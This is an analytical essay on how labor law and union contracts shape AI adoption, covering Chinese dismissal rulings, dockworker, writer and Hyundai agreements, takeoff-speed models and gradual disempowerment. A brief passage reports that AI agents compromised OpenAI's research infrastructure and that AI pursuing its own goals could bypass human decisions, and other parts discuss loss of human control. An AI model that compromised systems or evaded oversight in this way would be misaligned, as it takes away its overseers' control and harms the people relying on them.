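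The newest case concerns Kang, a cashier in Yantai whose employer automated its finance system. The employer had rated Kang unfit for every vacancy before the two sides met, and said at the meeting that it would not transfer Kang. Its own union objected in writing. A court awarded Kang a further 78,000 yuan, according to 水母网's *借口岗位被智能系统替代辞退员工* (2026) ("Dismissing staff on the pretext that a smart system replaced the post").

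Officials picked these cases for publication, partly to guide employers, so the cases cannot be used to estimate how often workers win such disputes. The rulings also do not formally bind other Chinese courts.

### Why choosing AI fails the test

All four employers relied on the same clause of China's Labor Contract Law. It lets an employer dismiss a worker, with 30 days' notice or an extra month's pay, if two conditions hold. First, a "major change in objective circumstances" since signing must have made the contract impossible to carry out. Second, the employer must have tried and failed to agree with the worker on changes to it.

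Guidance from Beijing's high court and arbitration commission defines such a change as one that the parties could not have foreseen and that makes the main terms of the contract impossible, disproportionately expensive or clearly unfair to fulfill. The Next Web's *China has decided that firing a worker because an AI can do* (2026) gives government-ordered relocation and a shutdown caused by new regulations as typical examples. In Liu's case, the arbitrators and courts reasoned that the employer had freely chosen AI in order to compete, and that adapting to new technology is a risk any business should expect.

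Ding Ye, who heads the labor division of the Hangzhou court, told reporters that from a company's viewpoint, using AI to cut costs is a necessary response to the market. But Ding said that dismissing the worker still passes the ordinary risk of technical change on to that person. The test therefore depends less on whether competition forced the employer to adopt AI than on who should bear the cost of the change.

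Zhou's employer also had a harder case to make because it was not in trouble. Sixth Tone's *AI Took His Job. A Chinese Court Awarded Him $38,000* reports that Judge Shi Guoqiang contrasted AI's cost advantage with reasons for dismissal such as closing a line of business or reducing losses. This could give companies an odd incentive to wait, since a profitable company that automates early has weaker grounds for dismissal than one already losing money.

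Chinese firms may still be able to dismiss workers because of AI in some cases, despite headlines to the contrary. Judge Chen Shiyuan in Guangzhou said an employer might succeed if AI replaced a kind of job in a way the employer could not foresee, resist or reasonably control, if the job had permanently disappeared, and if training or a transfer could not help. The Yantai court looked closely at whether the new finance system had made Kang's post unnecessary, which it would not have needed to do if AI could never justify a dismissal. The legal-services firm CBL Translations describes Beijing as strict, Shanghai as more lenient and Guangdong, the province around Guangzhou, as somewhere between them. It expects exceptions to be very rare, for instance where regulations allow only fully automated companies to operate.

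In Germany, an employer's decision to automate can justify a dismissal if the post has permanently gone, the decision is reasonable and the worker cannot move to another job, according to Deutsche Welle's *AI代替人类员工?* ("AI instead of human employees?"; 德闻, 2026). A Chinese judge would also ask why the post was eliminated. A German company may still pay more, however, because the law that permits a dismissal does not determine how much the company must offer its works council and staff to carry out the cuts.

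### Which routes stay open

No court in the four cases ordered an employer to stop using AI. The workers asked for money, and the employers' new systems were not at issue. A Chinese company that wants to replace a worker with AI still has several lawful options.

The simplest way to end the employment is by mutual agreement. The worker signs a termination contract, usually in return for at least the normal severance, so there is no dismissal to contest. CBL Translations suggests that paying more than the normal severance makes agreement more likely. The rulings strengthen the worker's bargaining position, because someone who refuses a poor offer now has a better idea of what a court might award.

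An employer can also reassign the worker, but the new job must be comparable. The Hangzhou court considered a 40% pay cut unreasonable. Judges and officials have recommended retraining and internal transfers in nearly all of these cases. For the employer, this resembles automating jobs as workers leave.

The third option is collective dismissal. The same statute allows redundancies because of "major technological innovation" if the employer still needs to cut jobs after changing contracts where it can. The procedure applies to cuts of at least 20 people or 10% of the workforce. The employer must explain its plan to the union or the whole staff 30 days ahead, listen to their views and report the plan to the labor authorities. Reuters describes this last step as government approval for cuts above 10%, which may be how it works in practice.

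A company in China can therefore cite new technology as a reason for dismissing 30 cashiers but not, in most cases, for dismissing one. In most OECD countries, by contrast, collective dismissals face stricter rules than individual ones. A large layoff in China is easier to justify legally but much more visible, at a time when the government is nervous about unemployment.

### What it costs to lose

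Chinese severance is normally one month's average pay per year of service, with part of a year counting as a half or a whole one. An employer that dismisses someone unlawfully owes double. For a worker with n years of service, that makes about 2n months' pay. If AI saves a share s of the salary each year, the employer recovers the money after

payback in years = 2n / 12s

The table applies this to the four workers, using the saving of 0.6 of a salary per post from the example of the insurer.

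| Worker | Full years of service | Double severance, in months of pay | Time to recover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou | 2 | 5 to 6 | 8 to 10 months |
| Wei | 3 | about 8 | 13 months |
| Kang | 9 | about 19 | 2.6 years |
| Liu | 15 | about 31 | 4.3 years |

Replacing Zhou unlawfully should cost about as much as cutting a post in the United States, where the average in company accounts is 7 months' pay. Replacing Liu costs 31 months' pay, the same as cutting a post in Germany. The penalty is small for a young technology company whose staff have been there for two or three years, but larger for a bank or state-owned manufacturer with long-serving clerks. Chinese law also caps severance for people who earn more than three times the local average wage, so highly paid programmers can cost less to dismiss, in months of salary, than cashiers.

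The reported sums mostly fit the formula. Wei's employer had already paid about 33,000 yuan in severance and 8,000 in place of notice, and the court added 35,000, for a total of 76,000, or about nine months' pay. *Beijing rules AI automation cannot justify mass layoffs, orders compensation*, on the website Leodex, puts Liu's award at 791,815 yuan. No other source confirms that figure, but it would imply a plausible salary of about 25,500 yuan a month.

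Zhou's award of more than 260,000 yuan equals over ten months of his basic salary, nearly twice what the formula gives. Bonuses may explain some of the difference, since severance depends on average pay. The Hangzhou government also says the company offered him 311,695 yuan when it dismissed him. If the company paid this and the award came on top, replacing Zhou cost it about 572,000 yuan, or 23 months' salary, and it would need 3.2 years to recover that by using AI. If the award was all he received, he spent over a year in litigation to get less than the original offer. That seems unlikely, because he celebrated the result as a victory.

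For an employer deciding beforehand, the penalty matters less than these totals suggest. It would owe ordinary severance even for a lawful dismissal of this kind, so breaking the law adds only another n months' pay, and only if the worker sues and wins. With q as the share of dismissed workers who do, the average cost is

n(1 + q) months' pay

If a quarter of them do, replacing workers with ten years' service costs an average of 12.5 months' pay each, which is more than the American average but less than the British average of 18 months. The savings begin immediately. If AI saves 60% of a salary, Zhou's employer would have saved 180,000 yuan for each year the dispute lasted.

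The share of workers who sue therefore matters, and it may be rising. Hangzhou's courts handled 12,359 labor disputes in 2025, 62% more than in 2024, though only some involved AI. But Eli Friedman, who studies Chinese labor at Cornell University, told NPR that the state lacks the capacity and the interest to enforce its labor laws rigorously (Michigan Public, *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists*). Weak enforcement lowers q, so a law that looks stricter than Germany's on paper can cost employers much less.

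### What Chinese employers have done since

Chinese employers have continued to cut jobs because of AI, but quietly. In June 2026, Reuters spoke to nine workers in technology, entertainment and advertising, and The Daily Herald's *China Inc deploys 'quiet' layoffs in AI adoption* reports their accounts. A contractor at a large internet company said the company had begun dismissing contractors in March, after ordering staff to use AI agents, and was hiring fewer graduates. An engineer in Alibaba's cloud division expected gradual cuts and attrition instead of one large round of layoffs. A senior manager at a financial technology company said private firms would have to tolerate some inefficiency to avoid mass layoffs that might threaten social stability.

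If the manager is right, part of the delay comes from political pressure rather than the courts. An employer afraid of officials will keep surplus staff even where it could afford double severance. Court rulings and political pressure also both encourage small cuts among people with weak contracts, so the interviews are not enough to tell their effects apart.

Some employers have openly raised the possibility of replacing workers with AI. Two weeks after his boss asked him whether AI could soon replace human coders, the Beijing programmer Fei Zhaojun and about 160 colleagues lost their jobs, according to *His boss asked if AI could replace human coders* (Chan and Fu, 2026). A cut of that size would normally fall under the collective layoff procedure.

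Chan and Fu also cite a survey by the market research firm IDC, in which the share of Chinese industrial companies using AI models and agents rose from 9.6% in 2024 to 47.5% in 2025. The Labor Contract Law had been in force since 2008, so strict dismissal rules did not prevent this rapid rise. However, the survey figures provide little evidence of the rulings' effect, because Beijing published Liu's case only in the last week of 2025. They also include any use of AI, however minor.

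Four court cases cannot show how far dismissal law slows adoption across China. The employers in them had already adopted AI, and a company that decided against it on its lawyers' advice would never appear in court. Comparing Chinese cities would be more informative. If courts in Beijing are stricter than those in Shanghai, companies in Beijing should replace long-serving staff with AI later than similar companies in Shanghai, but replace recent hires at about the same time.

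China's government wants fast AI adoption and few layoffs. Its "AI Plus" initiative aims for 70% adoption in key sectors by 2027 and 90% by 2030. *China Issues 18-Point Plan to Protect Workers From AI Job Losses* (Zhang and Fan, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidelines that direct officials to assess the risk to jobs before approving AI projects with a large impact. The guidelines also try to steer AI first to sectors with labor shortages or dangerous work, and more carefully into industries that employ many people, according to Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026).

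The State Council's guidelines only encourage employers to give affected staff advance notice and help them into new roles. *Chinese courts rule AI-driven layoffs and pay cuts illegal* (Wang, 2026) reports that Ma Yide, a member of China's legislature, had proposed a stricter rule requiring employers to file an employment impact report before replacing workers on a large scale. How much the guidelines slow AI projects will depend on whether local officials, who also have AI targets to meet, ever refuse one.

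### Contracts instead of law in the United States

Under at-will employment, an American company could have dismissed any of the four workers. As The Next Web points out, American law does not forbid firing someone to replace them with AI. A Senate bill would require companies to report to the Department of Labor every quarter how many people they laid off because AI had automated their work, but Congress is not expected to pass it soon. The bill would improve the data on such layoffs without restricting them, though employers would largely decide which cuts to attribute to AI.

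Unions can negotiate limits on automation that the law does not impose. The strictest prominent example is the International Longshoremen's Association's contract with container port employers on the U.S. East and Gulf Coasts, which followed a three-day strike in October 2024. Until the contract expires on September 30, 2030, employers may not build fully automated terminals or use equipment that works without human involvement. They may introduce partly automated equipment once they have agreed with the union on staffing and job protection.

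In the West Coast agreement of 1960, longshoremen accepted machines in return for guarantees, but this contract prohibits the last stage of automation, in which machines work without a human operator. The employer cannot get around the ban by paying individual workers, so it cannot simply weigh awards against savings. It can only wait until 2030, offer the union something better, or risk another strike. The contract delays these machines far more than those with a human operator, and may well steer investment toward the latter.

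Terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach already use automated equipment, which their union's contract permits. East Coast ports are under a different union's contract but have the same at-will rule and similar ships, so a lasting gap in automation between ports of similar size on the two coasts would be better evidence about the effect of a contract than most comparisons between countries.

After a 148-day strike, the Writers Guild of America, which represents film and television writers, reached an agreement with the studios that ran from September 2023 to May 1, 2026. The agreement did not ban AI, but studios could not require writers to use it and had to disclose when material they gave writers came from AI. Writers could use AI themselves if the studio consented.

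The most effective clause was probably the one on credit and pay, under which text produced by AI did not count as literary or source material. A studio that generated a first draft with AI and hired a writer to improve it could not treat the writer as someone rewriting an existing script, who would earn less and might have to share the credit. Generating the draft therefore saved the studio little of the writer's fee. Studios could still use AI for work outside the agreement, such as summarizing submitted scripts. The agreement did not settle whether studios could train AI on writers' work, though the guild reserved the right to challenge it.

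The two contracts bind only the employers that signed them. A port terminal cannot easily leave New York to avoid its contract, but an online producer that never signed with the guild can use AI to generate whole scripts. If such producers grow, the guild agreement will have had more effect on which companies use AI for writing than on the total amount of writing AI does.

### Robots at Hyundai

The South Korean carmaker Hyundai Motor faces a similar dispute over robots it has not yet introduced. In January 2026, Hyundai Motor Group presented plans to use Atlas, a humanoid robot from its subsidiary Boston Dynamics, in its car factory in the US state of Georgia from 2028. The robots would start by sorting parts and move on to assembly around 2030. Hyundai Motor's Korean union responded that no robot would enter the workplace without the union's agreement.

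The union's demand was not a fixed-term contract, but the union can back it up by stopping production at some of the world's largest car plants. Since March 2026, Korean law has allowed strikes over a wider range of management decisions that affect working conditions. The union's members have the most bargaining power before the robots work well, because until then a strike stops nearly all output.

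Hyundai does not need the union's consent to install the robots in Georgia, where employment is at will. If the union refuses them in Korea, Hyundai could therefore use about as many robots overall but install the first ones at its American plant, and perhaps later move production there too.

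## What growth models imply for takeoff speed

Takeoff speed is how fast AI's capability and economic effects grow once AI can do much of the work of AI research or of the economy. Labor institutions mainly affect how ordinary firms use AI. A Korean union, for example, may be able to keep robots off an assembly line, but it cannot stop researchers in California from using AI to build better AI. The effect of labor institutions on takeoff speed therefore depends on how much AI progress relies on ordinary firms.

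### Two feedback loops

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the research loop, in which AI systems do part of the work at an AI company, leading to better systems that can do more of it. In the economic loop, firms that use AI produce and earn more, and some of that money pays for the chips and data used to build the next AI systems.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calculates how strong the research loop must be to keep accelerating without more researchers or chips. Each improvement in algorithms must make AI enough better at research that the next improvement is at least as large. The paper estimates that 1% more research effort eventually makes algorithms about 1% more efficient, which adds 0.065 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined measure of AI performance. For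 the loop to sustain itself, each point on the index must raise research effort by about 15%, since 0.065 × 15% is roughly 1%.

So far, each point seems to have added 9% or less. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in March 2026 the company's research staff estimated they produced about four times as much with its best model as they would have without AI. Anthropic's models gained 16 points in a little over a year, so a fourfold increase works out to about 9% per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4). That puts the research loop at roughly 0.6 of the required strength. The staff probably overestimated their gains, which would make the loop weaker. But 9% is an average over a period in which the effect was growing, so the latest points may have added more.

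### Why dismissal law hardly touches the research loop

Dismissal law matters where AI threatens jobs people already hold, but the leading AI companies have been hiring. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that headcount at OpenAI and Anthropic grew two- to threefold a year between 2022 and 2024. Both companies are based in California, where employment is at will.

Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic already use AI heavily. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August, AI agents in the company's research organization ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every workday of human labor. As recently as May, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day. At Anthropic, Claude wrote over 80% of the code that the company added to its codebase in May 2026.

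People still choose what to work on. At OpenAI, very little of what agents write is high-level planning. When agents succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, a researcher had stepped in at least once more than half the time. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether AI could discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement.

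The work that AI does not speed up limits the whole process, a principle known as Amdahl's law. If AI does a share p of the work s times as fast, the total speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − p + p/s)

If AI does 80% of research work ten times as fast, research becomes 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did that 80% instantly, research would be only five times as fast. At the laboratories, the slow parts are judgment, reviewing code and waiting for computing power, none of which severance pay affects.

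### How the loops connect

When both loops operate, the condition that Cunningham and colleagues derive for a self-sustaining acceleration has the form

r + e × m > 1

Here r is the strength of the research loop, now roughly 0.6. e is the percentage by which 1% more capability raises economic output or an AI company's revenue, and m reflects how much the resulting chips and data improve AI. Dismissal law can lower e, because a more capable model earns less if firms delay using it, but it does not affect r. Suppose e × m is 0.5. Then r + e × m is 1.1, and a barrier that halved e would reduce it to 0.85, too little for progress to keep accelerating. If r alone exceeded 1, no barrier in the wider economy would be enough to prevent acceleration. Nobody has measured e well, so the example only shows when labor institutions could matter.

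Revenue is the most direct link between the loops. The leading AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, but most of their spending is still funded by investors who expect future revenue. A delay in Germany therefore affects research budgets mainly if investors conclude that this revenue will never come or will come too late.

Chips connect the loops in two opposing ways. Lower revenue means fewer chips later, but chips that customers do not use today are available for research. Computing power can be moved to other uses quickly. In August 2026, new security rules at OpenAI cut one kind of experiment on its most advanced models by 59% within a week, and experiments on other models rose enough to offset about 85% of the drop. Slow adoption by European banks could therefore speed up research a little at first and slow it down later.

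Both loops also need electricity and data centers, which local opposition can delay regardless of labor law. Such opposition led developers in the United States to cancel at least 20 data center projects in the first three months of 2026.

Robots could eventually make the economic loop much stronger. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes machines that extract materials, assemble more robots, and build factories, power plants and chips. Available hardware must at some point limit the research loop, but this industrial loop could keep growing until natural resources run short. A union like Hyundai's could delay robots in existing plants, but it would have no staff to protect in a newly built factory.

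Labor institutions may affect AI research most through data. A laboratory can generate as many coding problems as its models need and check the answers automatically, but it cannot easily invent realistic disputes over insurance claims. If insurers keep people handling those disputes, AI companies will probably learn less about them. Cunningham and colleagues consider it plausible that AI will accelerate first in narrow, easily checked work such as optimizing algorithms, while a lack of data holds it back elsewhere.

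### Davidson's model

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. The answer depends on effective compute, which is the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Davidson's best guess was that full automation needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation. The transition would then take 5.7 years if effective compute grew fivefold a year, or two years if it grew a hundredfold a year.

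Investment and automation both make takeoff faster. Davidson estimated that AI able to automate 20% of tasks could add about $10 trillion a year to the world economy. Companies were spending only about $120 billion a year on hardware and AI software research at the time, so they would have good reason to spend far more. AI would also take over research tasks earlier than most other work.

"Readily" means that a firm could automate the task profitably with less than a year of engineering and reorganization. The model includes no further delay between developing AI and using it. Davidson added one by judgment, guessing that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of tasks to being able to do all of them, but about ten years to go from actually doing 20% to doing more than 95%. Labor institutions are among the reasons for the extra seven years. They would have little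 effect on the automation of AI research, where Davidson expected use to follow capability closely, but they could still slow investment if companies waited for earnings before spending more.

### Epoch AI's GATE model

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates the economic loop in more detail. Investment buys computing power and better algorithms, these automate more tasks, output rises, and part of it goes into further investment. Once automation picks up, every tenfold increase in effective compute automates the same additional share of tasks until all are automated. If AI starts out automating 10% of tasks and needs 10,000 times as much effective compute to automate them all, a hundredfold increase brings the share to 55%.

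An imaginary planner, who wants to maximize people's consumption over time, makes every decision in the model. There is no severance pay, works council or hesitant manager. The planner does pay extra for building up machinery and other capital quickly:

total cost = I + aI²/(2K)

where I is the amount added, K is the existing stock and a sets how fast the extra cost rises. If K is 100 and a is 2, adding 10 in a year costs 11, but adding 50 costs 75. A labor institution could enter in the same form, as a cost that rises faster than the number of posts a firm cuts in a year. Canton's explanation for why large firms hold back rests on a similar idea.

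Labor institutions could also change how easily people move to work that AI cannot do. Tasks in *GATE* are complements, so plenty of one does not make up for a shortage of another. Suppose AI multiplies the amount of work done on half of all tasks by 100. With one plausible setting for how poorly tasks replace each other, total labor input is

1 / (0.5/100 + 0.5/h)

where h is the amount of human work on each remaining task. If nobody changes jobs, h stays at 1 and labor input does not quite double, to 1.98 times its old level. If everyone in the automated half moves to the other half, h becomes 2 and labor input reaches 3.92 times its old level.

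The model includes only two extremes, one in which workers stay in jobs AI could do and one in which they move to work it cannot do. A German insurer that keeps claims handlers in such jobs is close to the first, while one that retrains them for other work moves toward the second. Danish flexicurity aims for the second by moving people between employers. This suggests that growth depends less on whether firms can dismiss workers than on whether those workers end up doing something AI cannot.

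Epoch AI acknowledges that its model omits the middle cases and rules that reserve occupations such as judge for people. The model also omits AI's automation of research, so it would be a poor guide to a takeoff that begins in research labs.

### A two-year delay on an S-curve

New technologies usually spread slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again. A simple curve of this kind is

share using AI = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.55t))

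where t is the number of years since use reached 50%. On this curve, AI takes eight years to go from 10% to 90%. The table compares a leading country with one that follows the same path two years later.

| Years from the leader's halfway point | Leader | Country two years behind | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 10% | 3.6% | 6.4 |
| −2 | 25% | 10% | 15 |
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 25 |
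| +1 | 63.4% | 36.6% | 26.8 |
| +2 | 75% | 50% | 25 |
| +4 | 90% | 75% | 15 |
| +6 | 96.4% | 90% | 6.4 |

The delay stays constant, but the gap grows to about 27 points and then shrinks. A single survey is therefore weak evidence of how far behind a country is. On this curve, European workers, 32% of whom use generative AI compared with 43% in the United States, are only about ten months behind. That estimate is for chatbots, and the delay in delegated decisions could be much longer. The gap would never close if a country permanently reserved some decisions for people.

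Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, uses the same kind of shifted curve in a technical note on how poorer economies catch up. If AI is x times as expensive to deploy in one country as in another, relative to wages, the delay in years is

D = ln(x) / λ

where λ is the worldwide pace of progress. The formula can also stand in for dismissal costs. If they make AI 50% more expensive to deploy and the cost of AI halves every year, the delay is seven months. If the cost of AI falls by only 20% a year, the delay is 22 months.

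The S-curve also gives a rough estimate of how much revenue AI companies would lose if one region adopted AI late. Suppose countries that would otherwise bring in a fifth of the companies' revenue are two years behind. Early on the curve, these countries use about a third as much AI as they otherwise would, so the companies lose about 13% of their revenue. If revenue triples every year, they make that up in seven weeks. Strict dismissal law in continental Europe could therefore matter a good deal for Europe but barely change the global pace of AI development. Adoption would have to lag in the United States or in most of the world for lost revenue to slow development much.

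### Does adoption set the pace?

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that many causal steps lie between a more capable AI and a changed society, and that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when a laboratory develops it. They believe this would hold even if AI began to improve itself. On this view, labor institutions are one of many ways a society can shape what AI does, and the speed of research is less worrying.

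One reason for their view, as *Lab vs. Life* explains, is that the tasks easiest to benchmark tend to be least like complex professional work. The economic data so far mostly support this view. Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. Danish chatbot users likewise saw almost no change in pay or hours.

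Others expect AI's capabilities to get far ahead of its use, as Davidson's figures of three and ten years imply. This view is compatible with much of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Anthropic, which thinks AI may design its own successors, also expects bottlenecks outside the laboratory to determine how quickly most people notice change. For example, faster research cannot reveal a drug's effects over decades of use.

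The disagreement matters most for effects that do not require wide adoption. Anthropic released its Mythos Preview model only to selected organizations, yet within weeks the model had found more than 10,000 serious software vulnerabilities. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused part of its training for two weeks. Narayanan and Kapoor could count the agents' work as deployment, but no works council or dismissal law outside the laboratory could have delayed it. Davidson also expected that AI pursuing its own goals could gain influence suddenly by bypassing people's decisions about where to use it.

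Adoption probably limits how fast AI changes lending, insurance and most other ordinary business, and labor institutions can affect adoption there. Slow adoption gives much less protection against risks that begin inside an AI company.

### Does delay store up change?

If AI's capabilities grow faster than firms' use of them, people will still be doing a growing amount of work that AI could do. Delaying adoption might then make the eventual change more abrupt, because firms would hand over years' worth of that work at once.

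A constant delay postpones adoption without raising its peak speed. On the S-curve, both countries gain at most 14 percentage points in a year, but the second does so later. If a rule instead held the second country at 25% until the leader reached 90%, and it then caught up within two years, it would gain about 36 points a year. Something similar happened when London's newspapers finally replaced their print workers.

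Dismissal costs, by contrast, make adoption more expensive without forbidding it. The insurer that wants its money back within three years needs AI to save 0.19 of a salary per post at American restructuring costs and 0.86 at German ones. If other firms in each country need savings within 0.1 of those figures, how abruptly they adopt depends on how the saving from AI grows.

| How AI's saving per post grows | Time from first to last American firm | Time from first to last German firm |
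|---|---|---|
| By 0.1 of a salary each year | 2 years | 2 years |
| It doubles every year | 1.7 years | 4 months |
| The part of the salary not yet saved halves every year | 4 months | 2.6 years |

If the saving doubles every year, German firms wait longer and then adopt almost together, much as the argument predicts. But AI cannot save more than the whole salary, so the doubling must soon stop. The last part of the saving is likely to come slowly as AI nears that limit, which would spread out German adoption. Costly dismissal on its own therefore only weakly supports the idea of stored-up change.

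Some of the change also happens early, through attrition and new firms, and large German companies usually take years to restructure. Catching up quickly is expensive too. In the *GATE* formula, adding 50 units of capital at once costs 75, compared with about 55 when a firm adds 10 a year for five years. AI agents that can do the reorganizing themselves could weaken some of these constraints.

Change is more likely to build up behind a ban that ends on a fixed date. The dockworkers' contract that bans fully automated terminals on the American East and Gulf Coasts expires in 2030, and the machines will keep improving until then. If the next contract dropped the ban entirely, several ports might automate within a few years, and many dockworkers would be looking for new work at the same time. A contract that allowed a few terminals to automate each year would spread the same change over a longer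 period.

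## Whether labor institutions guard against gradual disempowerment

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces people step by step, without a sudden takeover. Labor institutions might slow this loss because they keep people in their jobs and give them a say in how employers use AI. But people can keep their jobs and still lose all influence over the decisions those jobs used to involve. Workers could also lose the power to bargain over automation. Dockworkers have that power because a port still stops without them, but few workers will keep it if AI learns to do almost any job.

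### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because they cannot run without human work. People also steer them deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but the paper considers this more visible influence less important. About 60% of American GDP goes to pay for labor, and consumer spending equals about 70% of GDP, so companies earn their money largely by making what workers want. A government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. Even harmful ideologies have had a limit, because one that ruins its followers eventually runs out of people to spread it.

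AI could remove this dependence. A company that lets AI decide quickly may outcompete one whose managers review everything, so even reluctant managers come under pressure to delegate. As wages shrink, people have less to spend, and companies have less reason to serve them. A government funded by taxes on AI companies loses little if its citizens are poorly educated, and with AI surveillance it has less to fear from protest. AI can also produce and spread cultural ideas whether or not they benefit people.

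Each loss makes the others harder to reverse. Companies that grow rich on AI can lobby for weaker rules and try to sway public opinion. Taxing them and paying everyone an income would restore people's purchasing power, but it would leave people dependent on a state that had come to rely less on them. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that this spiral starts in culture, where people form the values they use to govern everything else.

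Gradual disempowerment does not require an AI that disobeys or seeks power. People might grow richer while their influence shrinks, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to afford necessities.

Some evidence supports the early steps of gradual disempowerment, since firms do hand over decisions when it is profitable, and governments that need their citizens' taxes have reason to invest in those citizens. The later steps, in which the losses spread and become permanent, rest on argument because nobody has seen a large economy that did not need human labor.

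### What oil states suggest

The closest real cases to gradual disempowerment are countries that depend on revenue from oil or minerals. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that AI will give governments and companies the incentives such countries already have. If their revenue comes from AI, they no longer earn a return from educating and employing people.

*The Intelligence Curse* acknowledges that the record of these countries is mixed. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and one autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. From 1971 to 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Drago and Laine cite research that attributes welfare spending in Oman and other Gulf monarchies partly to rulers' fear of revolt,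 but they doubt that this fear would restrain a government with AI surveillance and armed drones.

Norway did better still, with an oil fund worth more than $300,000 per inhabitant. It was already a stable democracy with an honest bureaucracy when it found oil, which suggests that institutions that are already strong can survive the loss of the incentive that helped create them. But even an oil state needs people to run its ministries and army, so these cases cannot show what would happen if a state needed almost nobody.

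### Who would lose influence

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that most people could lose influence but doubts that everyone would. If AI does all the work and earns no wages, the income goes to the owners of capital, who are human, so the likely result is extreme concentration of power. The essay guesses that humanity as a whole is a tenth as likely to lose power to AI that does what people want as it is to suffer either such concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It adds that people would see a gradual loss coming and could respond, and that well-aligned AI might make better decisions than people do.

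Kulveit answered in the comments that ownership protects people only while a state enforces it, and that people can keep formal power after losing it in practice. Britain's tax authority, for example, still collects revenue in the name of His Majesty, who has almost no say over the money. Another commenter pointed out that English kings lost their power through a good deal of violence, including rebellion and the execution of one king.

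People disagree about whether power will end up with AI or with a few shareholders, but the difference hardly matters to a loan officer. Both sides expect ordinary workers to lose bargaining power once employers can do without them, and labor institutions would have to prevent that loss.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios treat people as passive. Past technologies provoked organized resistance, from the Luddites' attacks on textile machines to the Hollywood writers' strike, and the workers threatened today are often skilled professionals who may organize more easily. Jedlička also expects outcomes to differ between countries, with the European Union's worker protections perhaps absorbing job losses better. The criticism is fair for any scenario that omits resistance, but its evidence is historical analogy, and Jedlička concedes that the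 machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived.

Matthew Barnett, replying to Kulveit on a forum, asked whether a peaceful loss of human power would be bad, given that few people regret the decline of the aristocracy. Labor institutions could affect whether people have a choice about giving up power, though that would not settle whether the loss is bad.

### A job without control

An employee can keep a job and its pay without keeping control over decisions. To have control, the employee must understand a decision well enough to judge it, be able to refuse it, and have some power to change or stop the system that proposed it. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) describes a loan officer with this kind of control, who makes the final decision on each loan, controls when and how the bank uses AI, and can pause the AI if it turns out to be biased.

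*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that formal authority could persist after effective influence has disappeared, as it does for an officer who confirms 400 decisions a day. Conversely, a government examiner who can order a bank to change its lending model has some control over lending without working at the bank.

### Two banks over ten years

Suppose two banks each employ 100 loan officers to handle 1,000 small-business applications a day, which allows 48 minutes per application. Both buy the same AI, which soon assesses borrowers about as well as an average officer. At each bank, 8% of the officers leave every year.

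One bank operates under strong labor institutions, with costly dismissal, a works council and worker seats on the board. It dismisses nobody but stops hiring. A second bank can dismiss people cheaply. It fills its vacancies for three years, then dismisses 80 officers and keeps 20, replacing any of the 20 who later leave. These invented figures illustrate who gains and who loses.

| After ten years | Strong institutions | Weak institutions |
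|---|---|---|
| Officers left | 43 | 20 |
| Officers dismissed | 0 | 80 |
| New officers hired | 0 | about 35 |
| Time per application, if officers see them all | 21 minutes | 10 minutes |

The first bank has the better chance of keeping people in charge. Twenty-one minutes is enough to read a file and call the applicant, and the bank must pay these officers anyway, so letting them decide costs little extra. But dismissal law protects the officers' employment and not their authority over loans, so the bank could also move them to other work. That would make attrition much more profitable and leave the AI to decide alone.

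### What officers add to the AI's decision

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a Chinese lender to small businesses where loan officers made the decisions from 2016 to 2020 and AI made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023. The company then hired new officers and gave them the final say. It did so because regulators had capped interest rates, not because of labor law. Under the cap, the AI could no longer charge risky borrowers more and rejected too many of them, which held back the company's growth.

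The officers often overruled the AI. They talk to each applicant for about half an hour, and 61% of the loans they approved in 2024 were ones the AI had recommended rejecting. Compared with following the AI's recommendations, their decisions raised profit on 52% of loans but lowered average profit by about 0.5% of the amount lent. The comparison covers only approved loans, so it leaves out any losses the officers avoided by refusing applicants.

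Officers added more when they used information that is hard to record in a database, such as whether a borrower's family would help or why someone had sued the business. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, likewise concluded from a case study of lending that human judgment matters most in ambiguous cases. Officers did worse on complex applications, when they were tired and when they had personal ties to the borrower.

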